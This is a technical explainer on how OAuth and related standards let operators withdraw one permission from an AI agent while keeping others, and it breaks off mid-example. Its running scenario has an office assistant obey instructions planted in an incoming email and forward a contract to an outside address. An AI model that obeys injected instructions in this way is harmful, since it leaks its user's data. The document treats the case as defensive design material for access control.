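# Revocation granularity for AI agents: disabling one capability while keeping others active

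## How agents receive and use permissions

Revocation granularity is the size of the smallest piece of authority that someone can take away from an AI agent without affecting the rest. In a coarse system, the operator can only cancel the agent's whole credential, which stops it from working at all. In a finer one, the operator can stop the agent from sending mail but let it keep reading the calendar. The possible granularity depends on how the agent got its permissions. The standard method is OAuth, a framework that web services were using for ordinary apps years before language models could use tools.

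A language model on its own only produces text, so the user has to carry out the steps it suggests, such as opening the calendar, creating the ticket or sending the email (Granados, 2026). An AI agent does these things itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), applies the term "agent" to systems that act on decisions the model makes while it runs, which excludes chatbots that only answer. Agents act through tools. A tool is often a wrapper around a service's existing programming interface, plus a description of what the tool does and what inputs it needs. The model picks the tool and writes the inputs, and ordinary software around the model sends the request.

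The service that receives an agent's request treats the agent like any other client application and decides whether to carry out the request. Having a tool for the request does not guarantee that the service will allow it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes between available tools, which the agent can call, and authorization, which determines what the agent may do. For example, an assistant can have a working "pay invoice" tool but no permission to pay anything.

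The crude way to give software access to an account is to give it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which defines the OAuth standard, lists the problems with this. The application gets far more access than it needs, and the user cannot limit that access to part of the account or to a period of time. The user also cannot revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them, because the only way to do so is to change the password. OAuth was therefore partly a fix for revocation granularity, since it let users revoke access for a single application. With agents, the problem is how to revoke a single permission without cutting off the whole application.

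### From consent to result

Hardt distinguishes four roles. The *resource owner* is whoever can grant access, usually a person. The *client* is the application that requests access, here the agent. The *resource server* is the service that holds the data and accepts or rejects each request. The *authorization server* records what the owner has allowed and issues tokens, credentials that the client presents in place of a password.

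Suppose an employee, Maria, wants an office assistant to read her calendar. In the most common version of the procedure:

1. The assistant sends Maria's browser to the company's authorization server, with a request that names the permissions it wants.
2. Maria logs in there and approves the request. Her password never reaches the assistant.
3. The authorization server stores her approval and sends a code back to the assistant through the browser.
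4. The assistant trades the code for an *access token*.
5. The assistant calls the calendar service and attaches the access token to the call.
6. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this service, and that it covers reading the calendar.
7. If everything is in order, the service returns the appointments, and the software around the model adds them to the text the model is working on. Otherwise the service refuses.

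Hardt uses "authorization grant" for the credential that the client trades in at step 4. Here, *grant* means the stored record from step 3 of what Maria has allowed. The authorization server issues tokens from this record. An access token may carry fewer permissions than the grant, and it reflects the grant as it stood when the server issued the token.

Maria goes through the first four steps once. The last three repeat with every request, and nobody asks her again. When the access token expires, the assistant can get another with a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that it presents only to the authorization server. The new access token may have the same permissions as the old one or fewer. An agent that works for the company rather than a particular person can skip the browser and get a token with its own client credentials.

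Software decides what an agent may do both when the authorization server issues or renews a token and when the resource server receives a request. Withdrawing a permission has an effect only if it changes at least one of these decisions.

The permissions appear in the token as *scopes*, which are text labels. A token can carry several scopes, separated by spaces and in any order, and each one adds some range of access. Whoever runs the authorization server decides what each label covers. One company may define a single scope, `mail`, for everything a mailbox can do, while another may define `mail.read` and `mail.send`. OAuth allows both, but only the second company has a separate label for permission to send.

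### How a service checks a token

How step 6 works depends on the type of token. Hardt allows a token to be either an identifier that the service uses to look up the authorization or a container that holds the authorization information in a form the service can verify.

The second kind is a *self-contained* token, usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a short list of named fields with a digital signature attached. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* sets out how a service checks one. The service verifies the signature with a key that the authorization server provides, which reveals any tampering. It confirms that the expected authorization server issued the token, that the audience field (`aud`) names this service, and that the token has not expired, allowing a few minutes at most for clocks that disagree. Then it reads the scopes and decides on the request.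 The service does not have to contact the authorization server at any point. Bertocci notes that this arrangement is particularly common where different organisations run the authorization server and the service.

An *opaque* token is a string with no meaning to the service that receives it, so the service must query the authorization server about it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this query. The service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active and supplies details about it. Richer writes that "active" usually means that this authorization server issued the token, that it has not expired or been revoked, and that it is valid at the service making the query.

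The choice between a lookup and a signature check matters more for revocation than for engineering convenience. A lookup requires a network call but can return the current state of the authorization. A signature check avoids that call, but it confirms only what the authorization server put into the token when issuing it, and it will keep succeeding until the token expires. This is one reason why revoking a token may not end access immediately.

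### Passing permissions to another agent

When an agent hands work to another agent, the second agent needs a credential too. If the assistant shared its own token, the other agent would have all of the assistant's permissions. The alternative is *token exchange*, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. A client sends the authorization server a token it already has, the *subject token*, and asks for a different one. The client can name the service where it wants to use the new token and the scopes it wants there. It can also attach an *actor token*, which identifies the party that will act. The authorization server validates the request, applies its own policy and issues the new token, which often has narrower permissions. A token obtained this way is a *derived token*. The exchange doesn't affect the original token's validity or tightly link the two tokens,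 which makes the permission harder to revoke later.

In the derived token, the `sub` (subject) field names the person whose authority is being used, and the `act` (actor) field names the party using it. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They contrast it with impersonation, where the token names only the user and the service cannot detect that anyone else is involved. South writes that agents often still use impersonation, so a service's logs cannot distinguish Maria's actions from her assistant's, and counts this among the unsolved problems.

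When authority is delegated more than once, the `act` field contains another `act` field. The outermost one names the current actor, and the nested ones name earlier actors. Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level fields, so the earlier names are only informational.

Real systems may not fill in these fields consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, finds that existing standards define no consistent way to represent delegation relationships across token types. The proposal would distinguish the registered software (`client_id`), the party that gave the authority (`sub`) and the actor now exercising it (`act.sub`).

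### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers a set of tools, and an MCP client inside the AI application calls them. In the current revision, dated 2026-07-28, every call is a separate web request that does not depend on an earlier session. Each request now includes the tool's name in its header, so a gateway in front of the server can allow or block a call without reading the body, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The next revision is due on March 30, 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap.

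Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses OAuth with some of the options removed. The MCP server is a resource server, and the MCP client is an OAuth client. The client must name the server it wants a token for and attach the token to every request. The server must reject tokens not meant for it. A 401 reply means the token is missing, invalid or expired. A 403 reply with the error `insufficient_scope` means the token is valid but does not cover the requested operation, and the reply should list the scopes that would. An agent that gets a 403 reply of this kind can carry on with its other work or ask the authorization server for more scopes.

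An MCP server for mail may still have to log in to the mail provider, and MCP's rules forbid it from forwarding the client's token. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this second login and that it often relied on custom code. Token exchange is on the roadmap for the coming months.

Many agents are not set up in this recommended way. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the MCP roadmap acknowledges that existing servers rely on pasted API keys (fixed secret strings) and long-lived refresh tokens. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If five programs share one key, the service may not be able to tell which of them sent a request, let alone revoke a permission for just one of them.

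### The office assistant

Maria's assistant has grown since it started with her calendar. It now reads her calendar and her mail, sends mail in her name, writes to a code repository and pays invoices, all with one access token. Without the issuer, the expiry time and other housekeeping, the token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" },
  "aud": ["calendar", "mail", "code", "payments"],
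  "scope": "calendar.read mail.read mail.send repo.write invoices.pay"
}
```

Hardt notes that one authorization server may issue tokens that several services accept. Bertocci asks only that each scope in such a token clearly belong to one of the services the token names. Under MCP, the assistant would need a separate token for each server, unless the company put all the tools behind a single server. With separate tokens, the company could cancel the one for payments and leave the others active. Separate tokens would not let it stop the assistant from sending mail while still allowing it to read mail, because both go through the same service.

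Each of the five scopes stands for one *capability*, which here always means a permission to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource. In other writing about AI, the word usually means a skill of the model, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification uses it for the protocol features that a client or server supports.

The assistant has also taken on help. A second agent drafts and sends Maria's routine replies, and for that purpose the assistant has obtained a derived token and passed it on:

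```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-drafter",
    "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
  },
  "aud": "mail",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send"
}
```

Then an email arrives from outside with a paragraph written for the assistant, not Maria, that tells it to forward a contract to an unfamiliar address, and the assistant does so. This is prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) names it among the known weaknesses of current agents.

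The operator, in this case the company's IT department, wants to stop the sending of mail and nothing else. Maria has meetings to keep track of, the assistant is halfway through a change to the code, and some invoices fall due today. (Whether an assistant that has just fallen for a malicious email should go on paying invoices is a fair question, and a separate one.)

Otsuka and colleagues observe that an attacker can abuse an agent's access to tools without changing the underlying model. Revoking `mail.send` does not change the model either. The model can still write an email, and if the malicious message is still in its context, it may well try to send one, so the mail service has to refuse the request. The service also has to refuse requests from the drafting agent, which never read the malicious message and whose own token still lists `mail.send`.

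## What revoking a token does, and why it is too blunt

OAuth has had a standard way to revoke tokens since 2013. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), usually called RFC 7009, defines an address at the authorization server where a client can report that it no longer needs a token. Its examples are a user who logs out, changes identity or uninstalls the application. In each case, the client has finished with everything the token allowed, so the whole token can go. Maria's company, however, wants the assistant to lose one permission and keep the others.

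### What a revocation request contains

To cancel its refresh token, the assistant's software would send something like this, along with its own login credentials:

```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.company.example

token=r7Kq2vX9&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The `token` field is mandatory and holds the token itself. The optional `token_type_hint` field, whose two standard values are `access_token` and `refresh_token`, only helps the server find the token faster. If the hint is wrong, the server must search its other token types.

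A revocation request can specify a token but not a permission inside it, because the standard has no field for scope. Developers can register new values for the hint, but a hint only describes a kind of token, and servers ignore values they do not recognise. If a developer added a custom `scope=mail.send` field, a server that ignored it would cancel the whole token instead of just the permission to send mail.

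The request also has to come from the client. The server checks the client's credentials and confirms that it issued the token to that client. The IT department would therefore have to make the assistant's software send the request, or use whatever administrative controls the authorization server has. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention that users and servers can also revoke access in other ways, but do not define any.

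The server returns status 200 to a revocation request if it has revoked the token, and also if the token was already invalid, because the client couldn't do anything useful with an error and the token is unusable either way. The client therefore can't tell from a 200 whether the token was still active, which other tokens the server cancelled with it, or whether the underlying grant still exists. The error `unsupported_token_type` means that the server cannot revoke this kind of token. After a 503 reply, the client must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

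Notices that one company sends another about a revocation can have the same limitation. Google's documentation on linked accounts includes an example notice whose subject is an `oauth_token`.

### Which other tokens the server cancels

RFC 7009 requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens and strongly recommends that they support revoking access tokens.

If the client revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate every access token based on the same grant. If the client revokes an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token. Depending on the server's policy, either request may also end the grant. These rules can extend a revocation to several tokens, but they provide no way to revoke only part of a token.

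Two servers can follow the standard and still handle the same request differently. Lodderstedt and colleagues argue that this should not cause compatibility problems, because every client must already be prepared for a token to stop working at any time. That is true of the software, but an IT department still needs to know in advance what an agent will lose.

The server also cannot always cancel an access token early, because some services check only the token's signature.

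### Refreshing with fewer scopes

A client may be able to get around this by requesting fewer scopes when it uses its refresh token to get a new access token, which "The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework" (Hardt) allows. The assistant's software could list `calendar.read`, `mail.read`, `repo.write` and `invoices.pay` and leave out `mail.send`. The server would then issue an access token with those four scopes, and the mail service would reject any request to send mail with that token.

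However, the older access token still has all five scopes. Hardt's refresh procedure does not cancel it, and he says refresh tokens can get additional access tokens as well as replace expired ones. The assistant can hold both tokens and send mail with the older one until it expires.

The refresh token keeps its five scopes too. If the server issues a new refresh token during the exchange, Hardt requires it to have the same scope as the one the client presented. The client must discard the old refresh token, but the server does not have to revoke it.

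The missing permission can come back by accident. If a refresh request has no scope list, Hardt treats it as a request for everything the user originally granted. *Refreshing Access Tokens*, a guide for developers, says clients typically leave the list out and advises servers to repeat the scope they issued last time. That might keep the token narrow, but the assistant could still ask for `mail.send` by name and get it.

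In February 2024, Sachin Mamoru, an engineer at the software company WSO2, asked the OAuth working group's mailing list whether requesting fewer scopes during a refresh should also narrow the refresh token. Neil Madden replied that a client can never reduce a refresh token's scope this way. Kahrer (2024), in *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, agreed but pointed out that the server may follow its own policy and issue an access token with fewer scopes than the client requested, as long as it tells the client which scopes the token has.

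Kahrer's point gives the company a better option. It can set a rule on its authorization server, separately from any refresh request, never to put `mail.send` in this assistant's tokens. Every refresh will then return at most four scopes, whatever the assistant asks for. The refresh token still nominally covers five scopes, but the assistant can no longer use it to get permission to send. The older access token still allows sending until it expires or the server cancels it.

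Products have not always supported narrower refreshes. In the forum thread *Scope Narrowing Access Token with Refresh token*, a user reported that the authorization server Keycloak 17.0.0 ignored the scope list in refresh requests. Another user reported in *OAuth refreshing the access token scope bug* that F5's server rejected any list that differed from the original, even one with the same scopes in a different order. These old user reports are weak evidence about current versions, but they are a good reason to test a server before relying on this method.

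*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026) suggests that servers tell clients when a refresh token covers more permissions than the access token that came with it. An application could then start with an access token that only reads a profile and use the refresh token to get payment permissions when it needs them. This is a sensible way to avoid issuing powerful access tokens early, but it means that a narrow access token doesn't show whether anyone has withdrawn the missing permissions. The proposal does allow the server to narrow the refresh token at any time.

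The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is also drafting a successor to Hardt's standard, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2026). The October 2026 draft is the first to cover a user who has revoked only some scopes of a grant. The server may then issue an access token with the remaining scopes, and any new refresh token may be narrower too. This removes Hardt's requirement in that case. But the draft does not define a request for revoking only some scopes, and its list of extensions still refers to RFC 7009 for revocation.

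### What happens to the office assistant

Withdrawing authority can go wrong in two ways. *Over-revocation* removes authority the agent should have kept, such as Maria's assistant's access to her calendar. *Under-revocation* leaves the agent with authority it should have lost, such as the drafting agent's ability to send mail. Most available methods cause at least one of these errors, and some cause both.

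| Method | What stops but should continue | What continues but should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the refresh token, and the server also cancels the access tokens | Reading the calendar and mail, writing code, paying invoices | Possibly sending by the drafting agent |
| Revoke the refresh token, but the server cannot cancel access tokens | The same four activities, once the access token expires | Sending by both agents until their tokens expire |
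| Revoke only the access token | The same four activities, until the assistant refreshes | Sending by the assistant after it refreshes, and by the drafting agent |
| Refresh without `mail.send` | Nothing | Sending by the assistant with its older token or a later refresh, and by the drafting agent |
| Refresh without `mail.send`, then revoke the older access token | Nothing, unless the server also revokes the refresh token or the grant | Sending by the assistant after a later refresh, and by the drafting agent |
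| Set a server rule against issuing `mail.send` to the assistant | Nothing | Sending by the assistant until its older token expires, and possibly by the drafting agent |

If the company revokes only the access token, the assistant briefly loses the four permissions it should have kept, along with the one the company wanted to remove. It then uses its refresh token to get a new access token, which restores all five.

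The drafting agent appears in every row because its token came from a token exchange, which does not tightly link the new token to the old one. Whether a server treats the drafting agent's token as "based on the same grant" depends on how it keeps its records. The company could revoke that token separately, but the agent would then lose `mail.read` along with `mail.send`.

The company can also remove the permission crudely, by revoking the whole grant, changing the assistant's request to ask for only four scopes, and having Maria approve it again. Once the old access tokens are gone, the assistant has exactly the permissions it should have. But its work is interrupted until Maria is free to log in, with the code half changed and invoices due that day. That may be tolerable with one user, but with two thousand, the company would need two thousand new approvals to remove one permission.

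If the company asks Maria to approve the shorter list without revoking first, that may not remove any permissions. Under the IETF draft, each server's policy determines whether a grant covers only the scopes in the latest approval or also those the user approved earlier for the same client.

### Revoking a connection, a client or a user

The administrative controls in current products also tend to work on whole connections or larger units. For example, Resend is a service that applications use to send email. According to its *Revoke Token* page, revoking a refresh token ends the entire grant, and every access and refresh token issued under it stops working. Clients cannot revoke an access token individually, and a request with the hint `access_token` fails. RFC 7009 allows this because it only recommends support for revoking access tokens.

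Elastic, a search software company, offers two levels of revocation in its Agent Builder, which gives outside AI applications access to a set of tools through MCP. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* explains that an administrator can revoke a *connection*, which is one user's authorized session with one client, or revoke the *client* along with all its connections. If the assistant ran on this system, revoking Maria's connection would stop it from working for her but not for her colleagues. Revoking the client would stop it for everyone, and they could not reconnect without another active client. The page describes no way to withdraw a single tool or scope from a connection.

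These levels do not always match what users see on screen. In *External auth granular revoking*, a developer on Atlassian's forum describes an app that connects to Google Drive and Google Sheets, which Atlassian lists as two separate connections. When a user removes the Drive connection, Google withdraws all of the app's access. The Drive part of the app then asks for permission again, but the Sheets part fails because Atlassian still lists it as connected. The user has to remove everything and start over.

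A second forum thread, *Multiple OAuth clients in the same Google Cloud project revoking each other's token*, describes the same problem between two clients. Logging out of one cancelled the other's token. According to a reply, this is expected behaviour because Google ties tokens to the user's grant for the whole project, not strictly to one client. The developer's only fix was to split the project in two. These are developers' reports, not Google documentation, but they point to a risk in giving an agent one token per capability. If the server keeps those tokens under one grant, revoking one may cancel the rest.

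The bluntest proposal, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), covers all of a user's tokens with one request that names the user instead of a token. The authorization server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens, should invalidate the access tokens if it can, and must make the user log in again before it issues new tokens. Unlike an RFC 7009 request, this one comes from an outside party, such as a security monitoring tool or the company's login system. A 204 status reply means only that the server has started the process. The server can optionally send a separate notice when it finishes.

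If the IT department used this proposal to stop the assistant from sending mail, Maria could also be logged out of her own applications. The proposal is meant for situations where that would be the right result, when someone has stolen her account or she has left the company. Companies might want it because, according to Elastic's documentation, removing a user from the company's login system does not automatically revoke that user's connections to Agent Builder, and administrators must do it by hand. However, the proposal has no official standing, and Parecki's latest draft expired in August 2026.

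### The case for blunt revocation

Revoking everything at once has the advantage of being simple. The authorization server does not need to interpret `mail.send` or check whether another scope also allows sending. It finds the token, cancels it and, if its policy requires it, cancels everything else under the grant. Any client can make the request, and it only has to supply the correct token.

Deleting a whole grant is also easier to check than withdrawing part of one. An auditor can confirm that the deleted grant is no longer listed and that no tokens can be refreshed from it. After a partial withdrawal, the auditor has to compare the remaining scopes with what the company intended, then look for tokens the server issued before the change. Elastic keeps revoked connections visible for 90 days, so an administrator can see what was cut off.

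Simple rules are also harder to implement wrongly. In *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, Watson (2026) advises against letting a refresh token outlast the user's authorization, which would require the server to check both expiry dates at every refresh. Watson calls this a "potentially dangerous source of bugs" where the authorization model is complicated. The draft requires the refresh token to expire no later than the authorization, so that a forgotten check can't extend a client's access. Partial revocation creates the same kind of risk, because the token still lists permissions that the current grant no longer includes, and any service that checks only the token will allow too much.

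When blunt revocation goes wrong, the harm is often small. Lodderstedt and colleagues consider an attacker who guesses a token and revokes it. The legitimate client loses its grant and has to ask the user for permission again, but there is no further damage. This is a small nuisance if someone is using the app at the time.

Revoking a token is more disruptive when the application runs in the background. Watson notes that users are most likely to notice an interruption in these applications, such as travel or task managers that depend on a calendar or inbox. Maria's assistant is one of these, and it also writes code and pays bills. If the IT department can stop its email only by stopping its bill payments too, the department has a reason to hesitate, and the assistant can keep sending email in the meantime. So the safety of revoking the whole token depends partly on how willing people are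 to do it.

The argument from simplicity is strongest when the company no longer trusts the agent at all, because there may be nothing worth preserving. It is weaker when the company wants to keep the other four permissions. In Watson's draft, an authorization can have parts with different lifetimes. For example, a user might let an application identify them indefinitely but see their calendar only for a short time. A server that supports this already has to record when each permission ends, but RFC 7009 has no field for telling it to end one of them now.

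## Recording permissions so that one can be removed

An authorization server can withdraw one permission only if its records list that permission separately. If Maria's grant had a single `mail` scope, for example, the server could not revoke sending without revoking everything else in that scope. Her company therefore sets its revocation granularity when it decides how to record grants, usually long before anything goes wrong.

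### Units of revocation

A company can divide up the use of mail in several ways:

| Unit | Example | What the operator can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Broad scope | `mail` | All use of mail, including reading |
| Scope for one action | `mail.send` | Sending, from every mailbox the assistant can use |
| Action on one resource | Send from Maria's mailbox | Sending as Maria, but not sending from a shared invoices mailbox |
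| Action with limits | Send from Maria's mailbox, only to company addresses | Sending to outsiders, by adding or tightening the limit |
| Single call | Send this message to this address | One message that has not gone out yet |

With limits, the operator can narrow a permission instead of deleting it. The assistant leaked the contract by sending it to an outside address. A rule that allowed only company addresses would have prevented the leak, and Maria's colleagues would still get their replies. Similarly, the company could lower the limit on the size of invoice the assistant may pay without stopping payments.

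The smallest unit an operator can revoke is a single call, but cancelling one message does not stop the agent from sending the next. To stop all sending, the operator needs to change the rule that approves the calls.

Users may also think in terms of tasks. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to plan a picnic, which involves her calendar, the weather, maps and a park booking. She should be able to cancel the picnic and withdraw every permission granted for it without affecting the assistant's other work. OAuth has no standard command for this, so the application would have to keep its own list of which tokens belong to which task. A task includes several capabilities, and one capability may serve several tasks, so a grant has to record both the task and the capability if permissions are to be withdrawn by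 either.

### The assistant's grant in two forms

Written as a scope string, Maria's grant looks like this before and after the IT department removes the permission to send:

```
calendar.read mail.read mail.send repo.write invoices.pay
calendar.read mail.read repo.write invoices.pay
```

This edit is enough if `mail.send` is the only scope that allows sending and the company wants to stop sending from every mailbox. But the shorter string doesn't record the removal, so if the assistant later requests its usual five scopes and Maria clicks "approve", nothing in the string would make the server refuse.

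The company could instead store each capability as an entry with its own identifier. In a simplified format, invented for this example, the grant would be:

```
p1  read   calendar/maria   active
p2  read   mailbox/maria    active
p3  send   mailbox/maria    active
p4  write  repo/website     active
p5  pay    invoices         active
```

To remove the permission to send, the operator changes one line:

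```
p3  send   mailbox/maria    withdrawn by it-department, 4 Dec 2026
```

The operator can now use `p3` to identify this permission in a request, a log or a conversation with Maria. Because the withdrawn entry stays in the record, the server can refuse to restore the permission until the IT department agrees. The entry also names a mailbox, so the assistant could keep a separate permission to send from another mailbox.

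Neither edit changes the tokens that the assistant already holds. How services learn about the change is a separate problem.

### Structured authorization details

OAuth has a standard format that comes close to these entries. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a field called `authorization_details` that a client can use in place of scopes. The field holds a list of objects, each with a `type` that determines what else the object may contain. This format can express more detailed permissions than a scope for read access to a profile. For example, it can express a transfer of €45 to one merchant, or permission to read one folder and write to one file.

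The standard offers some common fields, including `actions`, `locations` for the services or resources concerned, and `identifier` for a specific resource. Maria's two mail permissions could be:

```
[
  { "type": "mailbox", "identifier": "maria", "actions": ["read"] },
  { "type": "mailbox", "identifier": "maria", "actions": ["send"] }
]
```

The server deletes the second object to stop sending. If the company had put both actions in one object, the server would have to edit the object's contents instead.

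Objects that combine several values are harder to edit, because each object allows every combination of the values in it. Suppose one object lists the actions `read` and `send` and the locations of two mailboxes, Maria's and the shared invoices mailbox, which grants four permissions. If the company withdraws only the permission to send from Maria's mailbox, no single object of this kind can express exactly the three that remain. Deleting `send` would also stop the assistant from sending from the invoices mailbox, and deleting Maria's mailbox would also stop it from reading her mail. The server has to split the object in two, one for reading both mailboxes and one for sending from the invoices mailbox. The server can avoid this by recording one action on one resource in each object from the start.

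The standard has no common field for naming an entry. The `identifier` field refers to the resource, so both of Maria's mail objects have the same value. A company can define an extra field for its own types, but a client can't add one itself because a server must reject objects with fields that their type does not define. The server can also keep entry numbers in its own database and leave them out of the protocol.

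Deleting an object doesn't always remove the power it describes. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of a service where `write` includes reading, so an agent can still read after an operator deletes `read` and leaves `write`. An `admin` privilege may cover everything. Because each service defines what its fields mean, the standard has no general method for comparing two sets of authorization details and warns servers against relying on a simple comparison of the objects. A revocation tool therefore needs rules for each type to work out whether any remaining entry allows sending.

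The company should also avoid recording the same permission twice. A request can combine scopes and authorization details, and the server must process them together. If `mail.send` remains in the scope string, deleting the `send` object from the authorization details may have no effect. The standard recommends that each service use only one of the two forms.

Clients also need to know what each type means. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that RFC 9396 defines no machine-readable description of the types, so clients depend on separate agreements with each service. This is manageable for a bank with a few registered partners, but harder for an agent that connects to unfamiliar tools. Some designers of agent standards still use scopes for ordinary permissions. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) keeps the space-separated scope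 string and recommends authorization details for financial limits.

### Updating an existing grant

RFC 9396 describes permissions but doesn't provide a way to withdraw them. As with scopes, requesting a narrower token leaves the user's original authorization unchanged, so someone has to edit the grant itself.

OAuth gives a client no direct way to refer to a grant. *Grant Management for OAuth 2.0 (Draft)* (Lodderstedt, Low and Postnikov, 2023) adds a `grant_id`, which the client can use to look up what a grant currently contains. The response can include the grant's scopes and authorization details, when the grant last changed, and whether the client or the authorization server changed it. This would let the company check that `mail.send` has been removed.

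To change the grant, the client sends the user through a new authorization request with one of two actions. With `merge`, the server adds the newly approved permissions to the existing ones. With `replace`, it reduces the grant to exactly what the user approves this time. Ordinary OAuth leaves each server to decide what happens when the user approves fewer permissions than before. To remove sending, the assistant's software would request `replace` with the four remaining scopes, and Maria would log in and approve them. The server would then cancel the grant's existing refresh tokens, but the rule for `replace` doesn't cover access tokens, so an older access token may still allow sending.

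Maria's approval is the main obstacle to removing a single permission. The management interface that Lodderstedt and colleagues specify lets the client query a grant or revoke all of it without her, but not remove part of it. They assume that creating or updating a grant almost always requires the user, which makes sense for adding permissions but can delay an urgent removal. As with RFC 7009, the request also has to come from the client, not the IT department.

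The specification's working group considered a more direct method. In an issue titled OpenID Foundation's *Grant Management*, a participant suggested letting clients delete individual scopes, authorization details and other parts of a grant. Vladimir Dzhuvinov supported the idea and had a use for it. Another participant replied that `replace` already allowed this and that reducing a grant should probably go through an authorization request. Dzhuvinov, whose use case had changed by then, agreed that `replace` would be sufficient, and the group closed the issue. The discussion did not cover an administrator who needs to act while the user is away.

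At least one financial network separates adding permissions from removing them. *Grant Management*, the documentation for the bLink platform run by the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX, requires service providers to support both `merge` and `replace`. A client must use `replace` to remove scopes or accounts, and a provider must not remove anything just because a `merge` request leaves it out. Wider adoption is uncertain. According to the OpenID Foundation's *5.1.1. Introduction recommends Grant Management*, a working-group member objected in May 2024 to recommending the specification in a final standard because of its low maturity and slow progress. Others thought a recommendation would encourage people to implement it.

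A company could avoid `replace` by using separate grants. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow a server to support several grants for the same user and client, each with its own `grant_id`. If Maria approved sending mail as a separate grant, the assistant's software could delete that grant without involving her or affecting the other four permissions. The disadvantage is that she would first have to approve each grant in its own authorization request.

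The IETF's *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP)*, published as RFC 9635, is a separate protocol that lets a client change its request for access after the server has approved it. In one example, a client with `read` and `write` access no longer needs `write`. It requests `read` alone, and the server issues a narrower token without asking the user again. The assistant could give up `mail.send` the same way while Maria is in a meeting.

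However, the server may remember the wider approval. In another GNAP example, a user approves access to two resources, Foo and Bar, but the client first requests a token for Bar alone. When it later asks for Foo, the server grants it without a new approval because the user had already agreed to both. This is useful for a client that wants to hold less authority for a while, but it doesn't protect against an assistant manipulated by a malicious email, because the assistant could drop `mail.send` and then ask for it back.

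A GNAP modification also can't alter tokens the server has already issued. The server may revoke them, and in the `read` and `write` example it probably would, unless it had marked them as durable. Only the client can request the change, because the client must sign the request with its own key. GNAP therefore gives a cooperative agent a good way to reduce its own permissions, but the IT department would still need its own way to control the grant.

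### Actions with limits

Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, proposes a token format for agents. The token replaces the scope string with a list of entries, each with an action and optional constraints. One example lets an agent search the web, but only on one domain and at most 50 times an hour. Another lets an agent create drafts in a publishing system. Services must match action names exactly, so `mail.send` would not cover `mail.create_draft`, and a wildcard such as `mail.*` is invalid. An operator could stop the assistant from sending messages and still let it prepare them for Maria.

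The format also has an option between allowing an action and removing it. A token can list actions that need human approval, and the service must refuse to carry them out automatically. The company could put `mail.send` on that list after the incident, if Maria were willing to approve each message.

As in RFC 9396, the entries have no identifiers, and the same action can appear more than once:

```
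"capabilities": [
  { "action": "mail.send",
    "constraints": { "max_requests_per_hour": 5 } },
  { "action": "mail.send" }
]
```

Under Cruz's rule, the service checks the entries in order and uses the first one that matches. Here the first entry limits the assistant to five messages an hour. Deleting that entry increases the assistant's authority, because the second entry then applies and allows it to send messages without limit. Deleting only the first entry's constraints has the same effect, because an entry without constraints has no limits. To withdraw an action safely, the server should remove every entry for it.

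The limits may also allow more than they appear to. The service counts requests separately for each token, so an assistant with two tokens could send ten messages an hour under a limit of five. The standard constraint for allowed domains restricts which web addresses the agent can call, not whom it can email. To let the assistant email only colleagues, the company would have to define its own constraint.

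During a migration from scopes, Cruz recommends issuing tokens that contain both scopes and entries. Older services read the scopes and newer ones read the entries, so the company has to remove `mail.send` from both. The profile relies on existing revocation methods, which cancel a whole token or check whether it is still active. The profile describes permissions more precisely than scopes do, but it has no request for withdrawing one entry from a live token.

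### One token per capability

If a token contains only one capability, cancelling the token has the same immediate effect as withdrawing the capability. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a research system that uses such tokens. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to allow it. If the engine allows the call, it issues a short-lived token for one action on one resource, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

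Each token is a signed record with 13 fields. The most important for revocation are the token's identifier, the agent, the action, the resource and the expiry time. A budget field sets how many calls the token allows. The rest record the purpose the agent declared, the session, the agent's trust score when the engine issued the token, the time of issue, other capabilities the agent must hold first, groups of capabilities it must not combine and a reference to the audit log.

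The engine issues tokens according to a written policy with one block for each capability. A block for the assistant might look like this:

```
grant send_mail {
  action: write
  resource: "mailbox/maria"
  intent: [reply_to_message]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_mail]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

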